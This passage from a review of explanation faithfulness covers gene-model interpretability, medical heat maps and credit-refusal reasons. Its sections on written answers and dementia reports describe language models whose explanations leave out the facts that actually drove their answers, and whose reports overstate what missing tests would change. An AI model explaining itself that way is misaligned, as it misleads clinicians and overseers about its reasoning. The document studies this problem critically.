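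These comparisons show that attention gave biologists almost no extra help in predicting the experiments' results. They don't show whether Geneformer itself relies on the attention weights that match TRRUST.

#### Removing the heads that match best

To investigate this, Kendiukhov switched off some of Geneformer's attention heads. Each layer has 18 heads, and each head computes its own set of attention weights. Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well they recovered TRRUST, switched off the best ones and remeasured the AUROC for predicting the CRISPRi results. Switching off the top 50 lowered it from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a statistically significant drop. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, which was statistically significant.

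| Heads switched off | Fall in AUROC: best match to TRRUST | Fall in AUROC: random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones. The last row doesn't fit this conclusion, since switching off 50 random heads had almost no effect. The result evidently depends on which random heads are chosen, so a single set of 20 is weak evidence about random heads in general. All the changes are also very small.

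A more serious problem is that the score seems to come from layer 13, the layer chosen in advance for the main analysis. Its value before any intervention, 0.704, is the same value Kendiukhov had obtained from the attention weights in that layer. A model computes its layers in order, so if the score in the ablation tests also came from layer 13, switching off anything in a later layer could not change it.

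The results fit this explanation closely. Switching off every attention head in layer 14 did not change the score at all. Neither did switching off the feed-forward part of layer 15, or of layers 13 to 15 together. (The feed-forward part processes each gene's activations after the attention heads have combined information from different genes.) Redundancy could make these effects small, but probably not all exactly zero. Switching off the feed-forward part of layer 8, which comes before layer 13, lowered the score by 0.005.

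The heads that match TRRUST best are probably concentrated in the later layers, where the overall match was strongest. If so, many of them may come too late in the model to affect a score from layer 13. Random heads are spread across the model, and 13 of its 18 layers come before layer 13. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect where the heads are rather than how much the model uses them.

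#### Why the raw outputs moved 23 times more

Another result supports this interpretation. Kendiukhov made heads spread their attention equally across all genes, instead of switching the heads off, and measured how far the model's raw outputs moved. Doing this to the ten heads that best match TRRUST moved the outputs 23 times as far as doing it to ten random heads. Yet it hardly changed the AUROC, while doing it to the random heads lowered the AUROC by 0.003.

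Kendiukhov takes the factor of 23 as proof that the interventions worked, and so as evidence that the other heads made up for the loss. But the raw outputs come from the end of the model, so they can reflect changes in any layer. Heads in late layers could strongly affect Geneformer's predictions without affecting the weights computed in layer 13. On this evidence, the heads that match known biology may matter more to the model's output than random heads do.

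The factor of 23 doesn't show that these heads supply information about regulation, since any disturbance near the end of a model might change its outputs a lot. A fairer test would compare these heads with random heads from the same layers and measure the accuracy of the model's final predictions. Until someone runs such a test, Geneformer's attention is a clear example of a biological match that adds little to a prediction, but no one has shown that the model doesn't use it.

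### What sparse autoencoder features respond to

Attention is only one part of a model. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* argues that attention maps reveal too little about individual features and how they contribute to a model's performance, so it uses SAEs instead. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applies SAEs to Geneformer and to scGPT, another single-cell model.

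Kendiukhov labelled each SAE feature by taking the 20 genes that activated it most and checking whether they were unusually common in any known pathway or other group of genes. In Geneformer, between 45% and 59% of the features in each layer received at least one label, compared with 29% to 34% in scGPT. One Geneformer feature was most active on genes for cell division, and another on genes for copying DNA. Kendiukhov doesn't report a comparison with a randomised model like the one in *InterPLM*, so it is unclear how much of the match with known biology comes from what Geneformer learned.

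The next test used data from cells in which biologists had turned down one of 100 genes with CRISPRi. These genes included 48 transcription factors listed in TRRUST. Kendiukhov ran the cells through Geneformer and looked for features whose activity changed. At least one feature responded for 92 of the 100 genes, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%) had responding features that represented genes the factor is known to regulate.

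This may have been because the SAE was trained only on K562 cells, so Kendiukhov trained another on a mixture of cell types. The number that passed rose to 5 of 48, but none of the original three were among them. With so few successes and no overlap, chance could explain much of the difference.

The 6.2% figure is a poor measure of what Geneformer has learned because the test was demanding. Kendiukhov used only 20 cells for each gene, and on average 2.5 of more than 4,500 features responded, which left few opportunities for a match. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the true regulatory relationships. The result is better evidence that labelling a feature with a pathway doesn't guarantee the feature will respond when a transcription factor that controls the pathway is turned down.

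### Switching off single features

Kendiukhov also tested whether labelled features affect Geneformer's output. This involved setting the activity of each of 50 heavily labelled features in layer 11 to zero, running the remaining layers and measuring how the outputs changed. Kendiukhov then divided the average change for genes that belong to the feature's label by the average change for all other genes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the outputs for the labelled genes changed no more than those for the rest.

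The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. The highest was 114.5, for a feature associated with holding back cell differentiation, in which cells become specialised. So for most of these features, the label gave at least some indication of which outputs would change.

This is better evidence than a database match, but the procedure is biased towards a positive result. Kendiukhov chose the labels from the genes on which the feature is most active, and switching off a feature directly changes the model's activations only where the feature is active. So the labelled genes would tend to change more even if Geneformer did not use the fact that they share a pathway. Comparing each label with random groups of genes on which the feature is equally active would remove this bias.

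The very high ratios also need careful interpretation, because increases and decreases among the other genes can cancel out, bringing their average change close to zero and making the ratio very large. For the feature with a ratio of 114.5, the average change was −0.208 for the labelled genes and only 0.002 for the others.

In scGPT, the same experiment gave a median ratio of 0.98, and none of the 50 features reached 2. scGPT may still use its labelled features, however. It normally receives the measured activity of every gene, but Kendiukhov had not kept those values and used 1.0 for all of them. This made the inputs unlike any real cell, and Kendiukhov thinks it probably hid some of the effect. The experiment would need to be repeated with the real values to tell whether the models differ.

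### Do influential features have biological labels?

The 50 features in that experiment all had many labels, so it could not show whether unlabelled features matter less. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off all 4,065 regularly active features in layer 5 of Geneformer, one at a time, and counted the features in three later layers whose activity clearly changed. Switching off a feature affected 343 later features on average, but the most influential feature affected 2,138.

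Of the 20 most influential features, 8 (40%) had no biological label, close to the 46% of all features without one. Kendiukhov instead contrasts the 8 with the 54% of all features that had a label. The similar rates suggest that having a biological label is only weakly related to how much influence a feature has. A researcher who studies only labelled features will miss much of what the model does, including some of its most influential features.

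The features' effects overlap. When Kendiukhov removed three features at once, the combined effect was only about 59% of the sum of their separate effects, compared with 74% for pairs. Once two were gone, removing the third often had almost no further effect. This kind of redundancy can hide a feature's importance when researchers remove it alone.

Researchers also cannot identify influential connections by looking for features that are often active together. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off 120 well-labelled features in four layers and recorded which later features changed. For three pairs of layers, Kendiukhov compared the changed features in the later layer with an earlier list of features there that tend to be active alongside features in the intervention layer. Between 91% and 95%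 of the changed features were on the list, which Kendiukhov treats as confirmation of both methods.

The overlap is no better than chance. Between layers 0 and 5, the earlier list contained 4,101 of the roughly 4,580 active features in layer 5, or about 90%, so a random selection of those features would have overlapped with the list about 90% of the time. The actual figure was 90.6%. The other two pairs of layers give the same result, at 95% and 92%. Because the list includes nearly every active feature, overlap with it cannot confirm which features the model uses.

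### When the label and the experiment agree

Some interventions did have the effects that the biological labels suggest. In *Causal Circuit Tracing*, switching off a feature for DNA repair in the first layer of Geneformer weakened a feature for the response to DNA damage in the next layer. In a separate set of SAEs trained on several tissues, switching off a DNA damage feature weakened another DNA damage feature in layer 5, and switching off the layer 5 feature weakened a feature in layer 17 for the step at which a cell commits to dividing. This follows a well-known sequence in which cells check their DNA for damage before they divide. Here, the labels match known biology, and the interventions show that the features affect one another.

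Features with many biological labels will often share one by chance. Kendiukhov found that, among connections where both features had labels, 53% joined features that shared at least one. But Kendiukhov started from well-labelled features, and some pairs had more than 100 labels in common, so the 53% needs to be compared with the rate for randomly paired features before it counts as strong evidence.

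A test of cell maturity shows more clearly when a match can be trusted. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping*, Kendiukhov studied 14 features that were more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. If these features represent maturity, strengthening them should make the model treat a cell as more mature. Kendiukhov tested this by multiplying each feature's activity by five in immature cells and measuring whether the model's output became more like its output for mature cells.

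| Layer | Features tested | Features that moved the output towards maturity on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 17 | 3 | 3 |

All three features in the last layer moved the output towards maturity in every cell. But nine of the 14 features moved it away from maturity on average, including one in layer 11 that did so in every cell. All 14 had the same relationship with maturity in the data, so a researcher who relied on the correlation alone would have been wrong about the direction of the effect for most of them.

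The effects were tiny, and multiplying a feature's activity by five may push the model into states that never occur with real cells. The success in layer 17 is also the least surprising, because only the output stage follows it, so a feature that is active in mature cells can affect the output directly. The effect of a feature in an earlier layer depends on how the later layers process it.

Kendiukhov compared the effects in *Causal Circuit Tracing* with CRISPRi experiments on real cells. The model's circuits gave the right direction of change 56.4% of the time, while guessing would be right about half the time if increases and decreases were equally common. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. An explanation of these circuits could therefore be faithful to the model and match textbook pathways, yet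 be almost no help in predicting what happens when a biologist turns down a gene.

Laboratory tests would be more informative if researchers did not reserve them for the most promising explanations. Zhou, Huang and Li recommend choosing sites at random from the whole range of importance scores, registering the choice before the experiment and reporting every result. If researchers also altered the same sites in the model's input, they could count how often a site that has an effect in the cell also changes the model's prediction.

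## Medicine: explanations that clinicians accept and what the model used

Researchers who build diagnostic models often validate a heat map by checking whether it highlights the lesion a radiologist outlined. The outline serves the same purpose as the mapped binding site.

The quickest way to check heat maps is to print a few beside the images and note that they look sensible. Rating the maps is more systematic. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism* (2022), five neuroradiologists rated heat maps for 2,500 slices of head scans that showed bleeding. They scored each map from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent) without knowing which of two methods had produced it.

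Other researchers measure the overlap between the map and an expert's outline. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the map and the outline each cover 100 squares of a grid and share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. A more lenient measure is the hit rate, which is how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline.

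All these checks measure plausibility. Once the map exists, a researcher can calculate the IoU without the model, because the calculation uses only the map and the outline. If the model in the invented pneumonia example relies entirely on the marker, the marker map faithfully shows that flaw. The map still gets an IoU of 0, the lowest possible score, because it does not overlap the cloudy patch.

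A faithful map of a sound model can also score low on overlap. Suppose a model recognises a collapsed lung from a short stretch of its edge. A faithful map would highlight only that stretch, so its IoU with the outline of the whole collapsed area would be low.

### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists. They trained networks to recognise ten findings on chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines of these findings, and three others outlined them independently, which showed how closely experts agree.

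GradCAM was generally the best of the seven methods. On average, its IoU was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The difference in IoU varied widely by condition. GradCAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The network was very good at recognising support devices such as tubes, with an AUROC of 0.969, but GradCAM's IoU for these devices was only 0.163 and its hit rate 0.357. The network may have relied on something else in the image, or GradCAM may have failed to show that it used the devices. A simpler possible explanation is the map's low resolution. A GradCAM map has 14 × 14 cells stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 140 pixels across and cannot trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues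 suspect that this coarseness explains much of the poor overlap.

They also explain why poor overlap cannot show what went wrong. It could come from a faithful map of a model that uses a shortcut, an unfaithful map of a good model, or an unfaithful map of a bad model. They conclude that researchers should not use heat maps to judge whether a model uses the right part of the image. They do not discuss good overlap, which is also ambiguous. In the invented example, the lung map overlaps well with the lesion even though the model ignores the lesion.

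The main comparison was also unlikely to expose shortcuts, because it included only images where the network had correctly detected the finding. A faithful map is most likely to look wrong when the model makes a mistake. In a separate analysis of all the images, overlap was somewhat greater when the network was more confident (a rank correlation of 0.285). Saporta and colleagues suggest that heat maps may be safer for confident positive predictions, but a shortcut can also make a network confident.

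### Randomisation controls for chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia. They measured how much the maps overlapped with experts' outlines and ran a randomisation control on the same maps. They measured overlap by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when the most strongly highlighted pixels lie inside the expert's outline and cover most of it.

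For comparison, they also scored a network trained specifically to locate the disease, and the average of all the experts' outlines in the training and validation data, which gives the same picture for every patient.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average picture | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

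For pneumonia, the fixed picture scored higher than seven of the eight methods. It contains no information about the model or the patient and presumably scores well because pneumonia tends to appear in the same parts of the lungs. Any study that reports overlap should include this comparison, since a score of 0.4 might otherwise look like evidence that the method had found something.

A method passed the randomisation control if its maps for the trained and randomised networks were no more alike than its maps for two randomly chosen patients. GradCAM passed for both diseases, but XRAI, which had the best overlap, passed for neither.

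XRAI divides an image into regions and scores each one, so many of the shapes in its maps come from the image whatever the model's weights are. The maps still depend partly on the model, because they located both diseases significantly better with trained weights than with random ones. Failing the control shows only that a map changed too little, not that it is independent of the model.

Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps. XRAI produced the most similar maps, which they count in its favour. But a method that responds only weakly to the weights will produce similar maps for any two networks, so it can do well on this test because of the same fault that makes it do badly on the randomisation control.

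Guided BackProp passed the control here, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps of everyday photographs barely changed when they randomised the network. The two studies used different images and different rules for what counts as a change. A hospital can't assume that a method's result on one kind of image will hold for another.

### Dermatologists' ratings of melanoma maps

Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, asked whether heat maps match the signs that doctors look for in melanoma. Two dermatologists from the research team graded 100 images for asymmetry, irregular borders and variation in colour, then graded the heat maps for the same signs without knowing which method had produced each map.

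| Method | Full or partial agreement with the clinical signs | Dermatologists' preference |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 93.6% | Among the top two |
| LIME | 89.8% | Fourth |
| GradCAM++ | 88.0% | Among the top two |
| Eigen-CAM | 86.4% | Fifth |
| Score-CAM | 84.6% | Third |

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that there is significant agreement between the maps and the signs dermatologists use. This describes the maps fairly, but several features of the study's design made agreement likely however the model worked. A separate network had already isolated the lesion in the image, removing most of the background where a shortcut might have been. A map that follows the shape of an asymmetric lesion will also be asymmetric, even if the model does not use asymmetry.

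All 100 images were melanomas that the model had classified correctly. Its specificity was 0.79, so it misclassified about a fifth of harmless lesions as melanoma. Maps of those errors would have been more informative. If the dermatologists had found the signs of melanoma in them as often as in the maps of correct predictions, the signs would have been little help in telling correct predictions from wrong ones.

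The dermatologists ranked LIME fourth although it had the second-highest agreement with clinical signs, so their preferences depended on more than that agreement. Neither ranking shows which method was most faithful to the model.

### Imaging studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ratings and overlap to judge new models. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 GradCAM maps of a conventional network for three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper presents this as a weakness of the conventional network compared with its own, but GradCAM could be at fault instead.

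*Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps* (2026) measures how much of the GradCAM heat falls inside the brain. It doesn't specify which part of the brain should matter, which sensibly avoids rewarding maps for repeating existing theories of schizophrenia. The paper treats heat outside the brain as a sign that the model has learned something unreliable. That inference holds only if GradCAM describes the model faithfully.

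*MedicalPatchNet* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the model. The new model scores each patch of a chest X-ray separately and combines the scores, so a map of the scores shows what each patch contributed to the prediction. The paper then measures how much these maps overlap with the outlines that Saporta and colleagues collected. Poor overlap here is evidence about the model, because the model's design determines how the map relates to the prediction.

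### Asthma as a sign of low risk

The best-known example of a faithful explanation that doctors found absurd came from a similarly transparent model. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

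Doctors on the project worked out why. Hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. The researchers assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could not inspect the network to find out what else it had learned, so they chose a less accurate model they could read.

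In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) returned to the data with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features. This model also treated asthma as lowering the risk. The contributions are the model, and their sum determines the prediction, so no ablation was needed to show that this explanation was faithful. A doctor who disagrees with the asthma contribution can change it and know exactly how every prediction will change.

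The model could not show why asthma appeared to be protective, but doctors who knew how hospitals treated these patients explained it. Their medical knowledge was essential, but they used it to judge the model after they had established what the model did. If they had instead used it to judge the explanation of the model's behavior, and rejected that explanation as implausible, they would have missed the danger.

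### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Most image models don't have such a readable structure, so researchers have to find their shortcuts by experiment. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, many developers collected X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. A network could do well on such data by recognising each image's source.

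DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on data of this kind. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same sources but much less accurate on images from elsewhere. Feature attribution highlighted parts of the lungs in some images, but also the edges of the picture and the markers that show left and right. The researchers trained a second kind of network to turn a negative image into one resembling the positive ones, and it altered markers and edges as well as lungs.

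The fall in accuracy at new hospitals might have been due to less seriously ill patients there, and the attribution method might have been unfaithful. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays. Exchanging the markers of positive and negative images, for example, changed the networks' output, which confirmed the part of the explanation about the markers.

### How often researchers test faithfulness

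Tests like these are rare in dental imaging. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 studies published between 2022 and 2026 and recorded the main way each study evaluated its explanations.

| Main evaluation | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Qualitative assessment | 27 | 44.3% |
| Review by experts or clinicians | 12 | 19.7% |
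| Other quantitative analysis | 8 | 13.1% |
| Comparison with marked regions | 6 | 9.8% |
| Feature importance | 3 | 4.9% |
| Ablation | 2 | 3.3% |
| Usability | 2 | 3.3% |
| Questionnaire | 1 | 1.6% |

In 56 of the 61 studies, researchers checked whether the explanation highlighted a sensible place, usually just by looking. Al-Hammad and colleagues found no study that formally tested faithfulness, so they evidently did not count the two ablation studies. They do not explain why, but in machine learning an ablation study often means rebuilding a model without one of its components to see whether accuracy falls, which would not test an explanation.

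Only one study measured clinicians' trust, and only two tested the model on data from another institution. A model can seem excellent until someone tests it on images from elsewhere, as happened with the COVID-19 networks. Most of the studies used neither of the tests that could reveal a shortcut, so dentists who read this literature have little protection against one.

Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, have proposed a more complete evaluation. Their framework, *Evaluating Explainability*, scores four properties separately: consistency when the image changes slightly, plausibility, faithfulness (which it calls fidelity) and usefulness. In its example, a map that highlights patient information in the background of a scan would have low plausibility but could be faithful to a flawed classifier.

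The framework's order of testing conflicts with this insight. Under the framework, a method should pass tests of consistency, plausibility and faithfulness, in that order, before clinicians assess its usefulness. A developer who followed this order strictly could discard the map of the flawed classifier as implausible and never learn that it was faithful. Testing faithfulness first would avoid this.

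*Evaluating Explainability* demonstrates the tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain a lesion at a known position. It compares Eigen-CAM, which highlights the strongest overall pattern in a network's activity, with Ablation-CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records how much each one affects the prediction. Ablation-CAM was more plausible and more faithful. Masking the area it highlighted made the network less accurate, whereas masking Eigen-CAM's area did not.

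One of the illustrations is less convincing. When the researchers removed the hottest area from an image, the heat map changed a lot but the prediction stayed the same. They present this as a sign of higher faithfulness. In a deletion test, it would be evidence against the map, because the network reached the same answer without the area the map marked as most important.

### Written answers to medical questions

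Language models explain their answers in words, which gives a doctor more to agree with than a coloured patch. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations mention the facts that influenced the answer, using 30 questions from medical licensing exams. Each question described an imaginary patient and offered several answers.

A helper model first listed the concepts in a question, such as the patient's age or vital signs, and rewrote the question without each of them in turn. The model under test then answered every version 50 times. Matton and colleagues calculated two numbers for each concept:

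- **Its effect** is how far the distribution of answers moved when the concept was missing. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart.
- **Its implied effect** is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter and leave out the ones that don't. To reduce noise, Matton and colleagues estimated the effects for all the questions together, assuming similar concepts have effects of similar size.

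In one question, a 19-year-old woman collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert when she reaches hospital, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
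| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

If there were only two possible answers and the model normally chose one of them 90% of the time, an effect of 0.31 would mean a drop to 60%, and an effect of 0.07 a drop to about 77%. The explanations never mentioned the concept with the largest effect.

A doctor would have no reason to object, because low blood pressure and refusing food are sensible to consider. Omitting the patient's mental state is good evidence of unfaithfulness, since removing it from the case changed the answers. The small effect of the vital signs is weaker evidence. Several details suggest an eating disorder, so the model may use the vital signs and still reach the same answer without them. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

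Across all 30 questions, the faithfulness score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models could be due to chance. Newer models have replaced all three.

### Checking claims about missing tests

A written explanation can contain claims that a heat map can't, such as that another test would change the diagnosis. Kamalov (2026) tested such claims by experiment in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*. A prediction model estimated the probability that a patient with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within three years. A language model then turned the prediction and its feature attributions into a report for a doctor.

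The study used 307 patients with complete records. Kamalov hid the results of up to four tests from the prediction model: an MRI scan, a genetic test, a spinal fluid analysis, and an amyloid PET scan, which shows protein deposits in the brain. Kamalov could then restore the results to check whether a claim about them was true.

Suppose a report claims that obtaining an amyloid PET scan would change the assessment, and the prediction model's estimate without the scan is 0.35. Kamalov restores the patient's real scan result and runs the model again. The claim is correct if the estimate changes by at least 0.10, a threshold set in advance, so it is correct if the estimate rises to 0.52 and wrong if it rises only to 0.41. This tests whether the claim is faithful to the prediction model, not whether a doctor would find the scan worthwhile.

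The table shows how often such claims were correct. Of the four language models, three were small models from the Qwen2.5 family, which anyone can download, and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| How the language model wrote the report | Qwen2.5 models | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 38.7% | 16.8% |
| Free text, told which tests were missing | 26.8% | 6.3% |
| Template with a field for each missing test | 40.5% | 81.5% |
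| Template, with wrong claims sent back for revision | 69.4% | 99.9% |

Restoring a test changed the prediction by 0.10 or more for only about 26% of the Qwen models' claims and 17% of Claude's, so a program that always predicted no change would have been right about 74% and 83% of the time. Even the Qwen models' revised claims were poor compared with this baseline. For amyloid PET, the models claimed 83% of the time that the scan would matter, but it mattered 34% of the time.

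Kamalov concludes that Claude tended to make the opposite error and treat the available evidence as sufficient. This is true of Claude's claims as a whole but can hardly be true of its free text. If Claude had usually predicted no change in its free text, it should have been right much more often than 6–17% of the time.

The 99.9% would also be hard to achieve in a clinic, because the checking program knew the hidden test result, while a patient who has not had a scan has no result to restore. A doctor could instead run the model on several possible results, but that would show only whether the scan might matter.

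#### Errors that began before the report

Some of the errors came from the feature attributions. The prediction model needs a way to handle a missing test, such as filling in the average result of other patients, and the attribution method may then give credit to a test that the patient never had. Across five ways of handling missing tests, those tests received 12–23% of all attribution, and 28–45% when all four tests were missing. Some of this credit is correct, because a model can learn something from the fact that a test is missing. But the more credit the missing tests received, the more often the Qwen models' reports cited them as evidence.

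Kamalov also examined 50 of the Qwen models' reports in detail. An AI model drafted the assessments, and a memory clinic physician confirmed them all without changes. Of the 50 reports, 27 contained a factual error about the patient or got the direction of an effect wrong, such as presenting a feature that lowered the predicted risk as one that raised it. The assessments included a usefulness rating from 1 to 5. Fourteen reports received a 1 or 2, so at least 13 of the 27 reports with errors received a 3 or higher.

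The ratings still carried some information about accuracy. The average rose from 2.1 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.0 for the largest, and in a larger sample the share of correct statements about direction also rose, from 74% to 92%. However, the physician had the patient's data and the attributions available, which a doctor reading a report in a busy clinic might not consult. The statements about direction were checked only against the attributions, so a statement could count as correct and still misdescribe the prediction model.

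### Can explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

Even a faithful explanation protects patients only if clinicians act on it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

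Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density.

| Information shown | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 percentage points |
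| Normal model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The uncertainty range was about 3 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is possible. Even a 7-point gain would not have fully offset the harm from the biased predictions.

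In the asthma case, by contrast, doctors saw the problem as soon as they read the rule, which described how the model treated every patient with asthma. A clinician who sees a single heat map highlighting the bones has to infer the model's general behavior from it, and may not know that a model can be biased in this way. Doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to models whose maps highlighted the wrong place, but their only task was to judge the model. Clinicians with a patient to diagnose may pay less attention to the map.

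*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* recorded where intensive care doctors looked. The doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis, prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and then saw an AI recommendation with an explanation. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, so they seem to have noticed something was wrong. But they did not look longer at the explanations of unsafe recommendations. Their ratings of the explanations' usefulness were also unrelated to how long they had looked at them.

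Heat maps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of studies with clinicians, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

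None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the explanation's content, because a clinician might respond to any coloured map or list of reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) uses a better control. The researchers kept the AI's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons for it, so that each feature appeared with another feature's contribution, and did not tell the clinicians. If clinicians do equally well with real and shuffled reasons, any benefit from the real ones does not come from their description of the model. With only ten cases, the study could detect only a large difference.

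## Credit: whether the stated reasons for a refusal are the model's reasons

A US lender that refuses someone credit must send them an adverse action notice giving the principal reasons for the refusal. The law requires these reasons to be accurate, so lenders have less freedom than biologists and doctors to decide whether to check that an explanation is faithful to a model.

### What the law requires

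The Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates this duty, and section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the act, sets out the details. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" by the lender. A lender with a scoring system may give as reasons only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out a principal one. Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring the notice to be faithful to the model.

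Faithfulness matters to both purposes of the notice. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short or to spot errors in their records. A lender that could give any plausible reason might refuse someone because of race and blame a short credit history. An applicant with a false entry on file might never learn that it had affected the decision.

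Lenders may choose how to find the principal reasons for a refusal, and they needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, add that the rules discourage lenders from giving more than four reasons, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was a key factor. Some reasons may come from outside the model, for example if a lender turns down everyone with a bankruptcy on file.

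In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator in this field, issued a circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms. The bureau reminded lenders to validate any method that explains a complex model by approximating it, but did not specify how. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for notices. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), the same day it withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025).

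The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the act and the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), a US advocacy group, argues that the bureau withdrew the documents because it preferred not to give guidance, not because it found their reasoning faulty. Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the law on notices is unchanged. A 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B but did not change the notice requirement. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups.

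### From a score to a list of reasons

Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed, and for which the bank later filed a patent application. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
2. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
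3. Divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. The calculation averages over all orders, as SHAP does, but it starts from the reference applicant instead of the model's average prediction and switches one factor at a time to the refused applicant's value. A factor's share is called its Shapley value.
4. Give the factors with the largest shares as the reasons.

Many lenders then translate the factors into standard phrases. The samples in Regulation B include "Length of employment" and "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

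For example, suppose a model adds up risk points from two features. It adds 10 points for each missed payment and half a point for each percentage point of the card limit in use. It adds another 10 points if the applicant has missed a payment and uses more than half of the limit. The lender refuses applicants with more than 35 points. An applicant with two missed payments who uses 80% of the limit gets 20 + 40 + 10 = 70 points.

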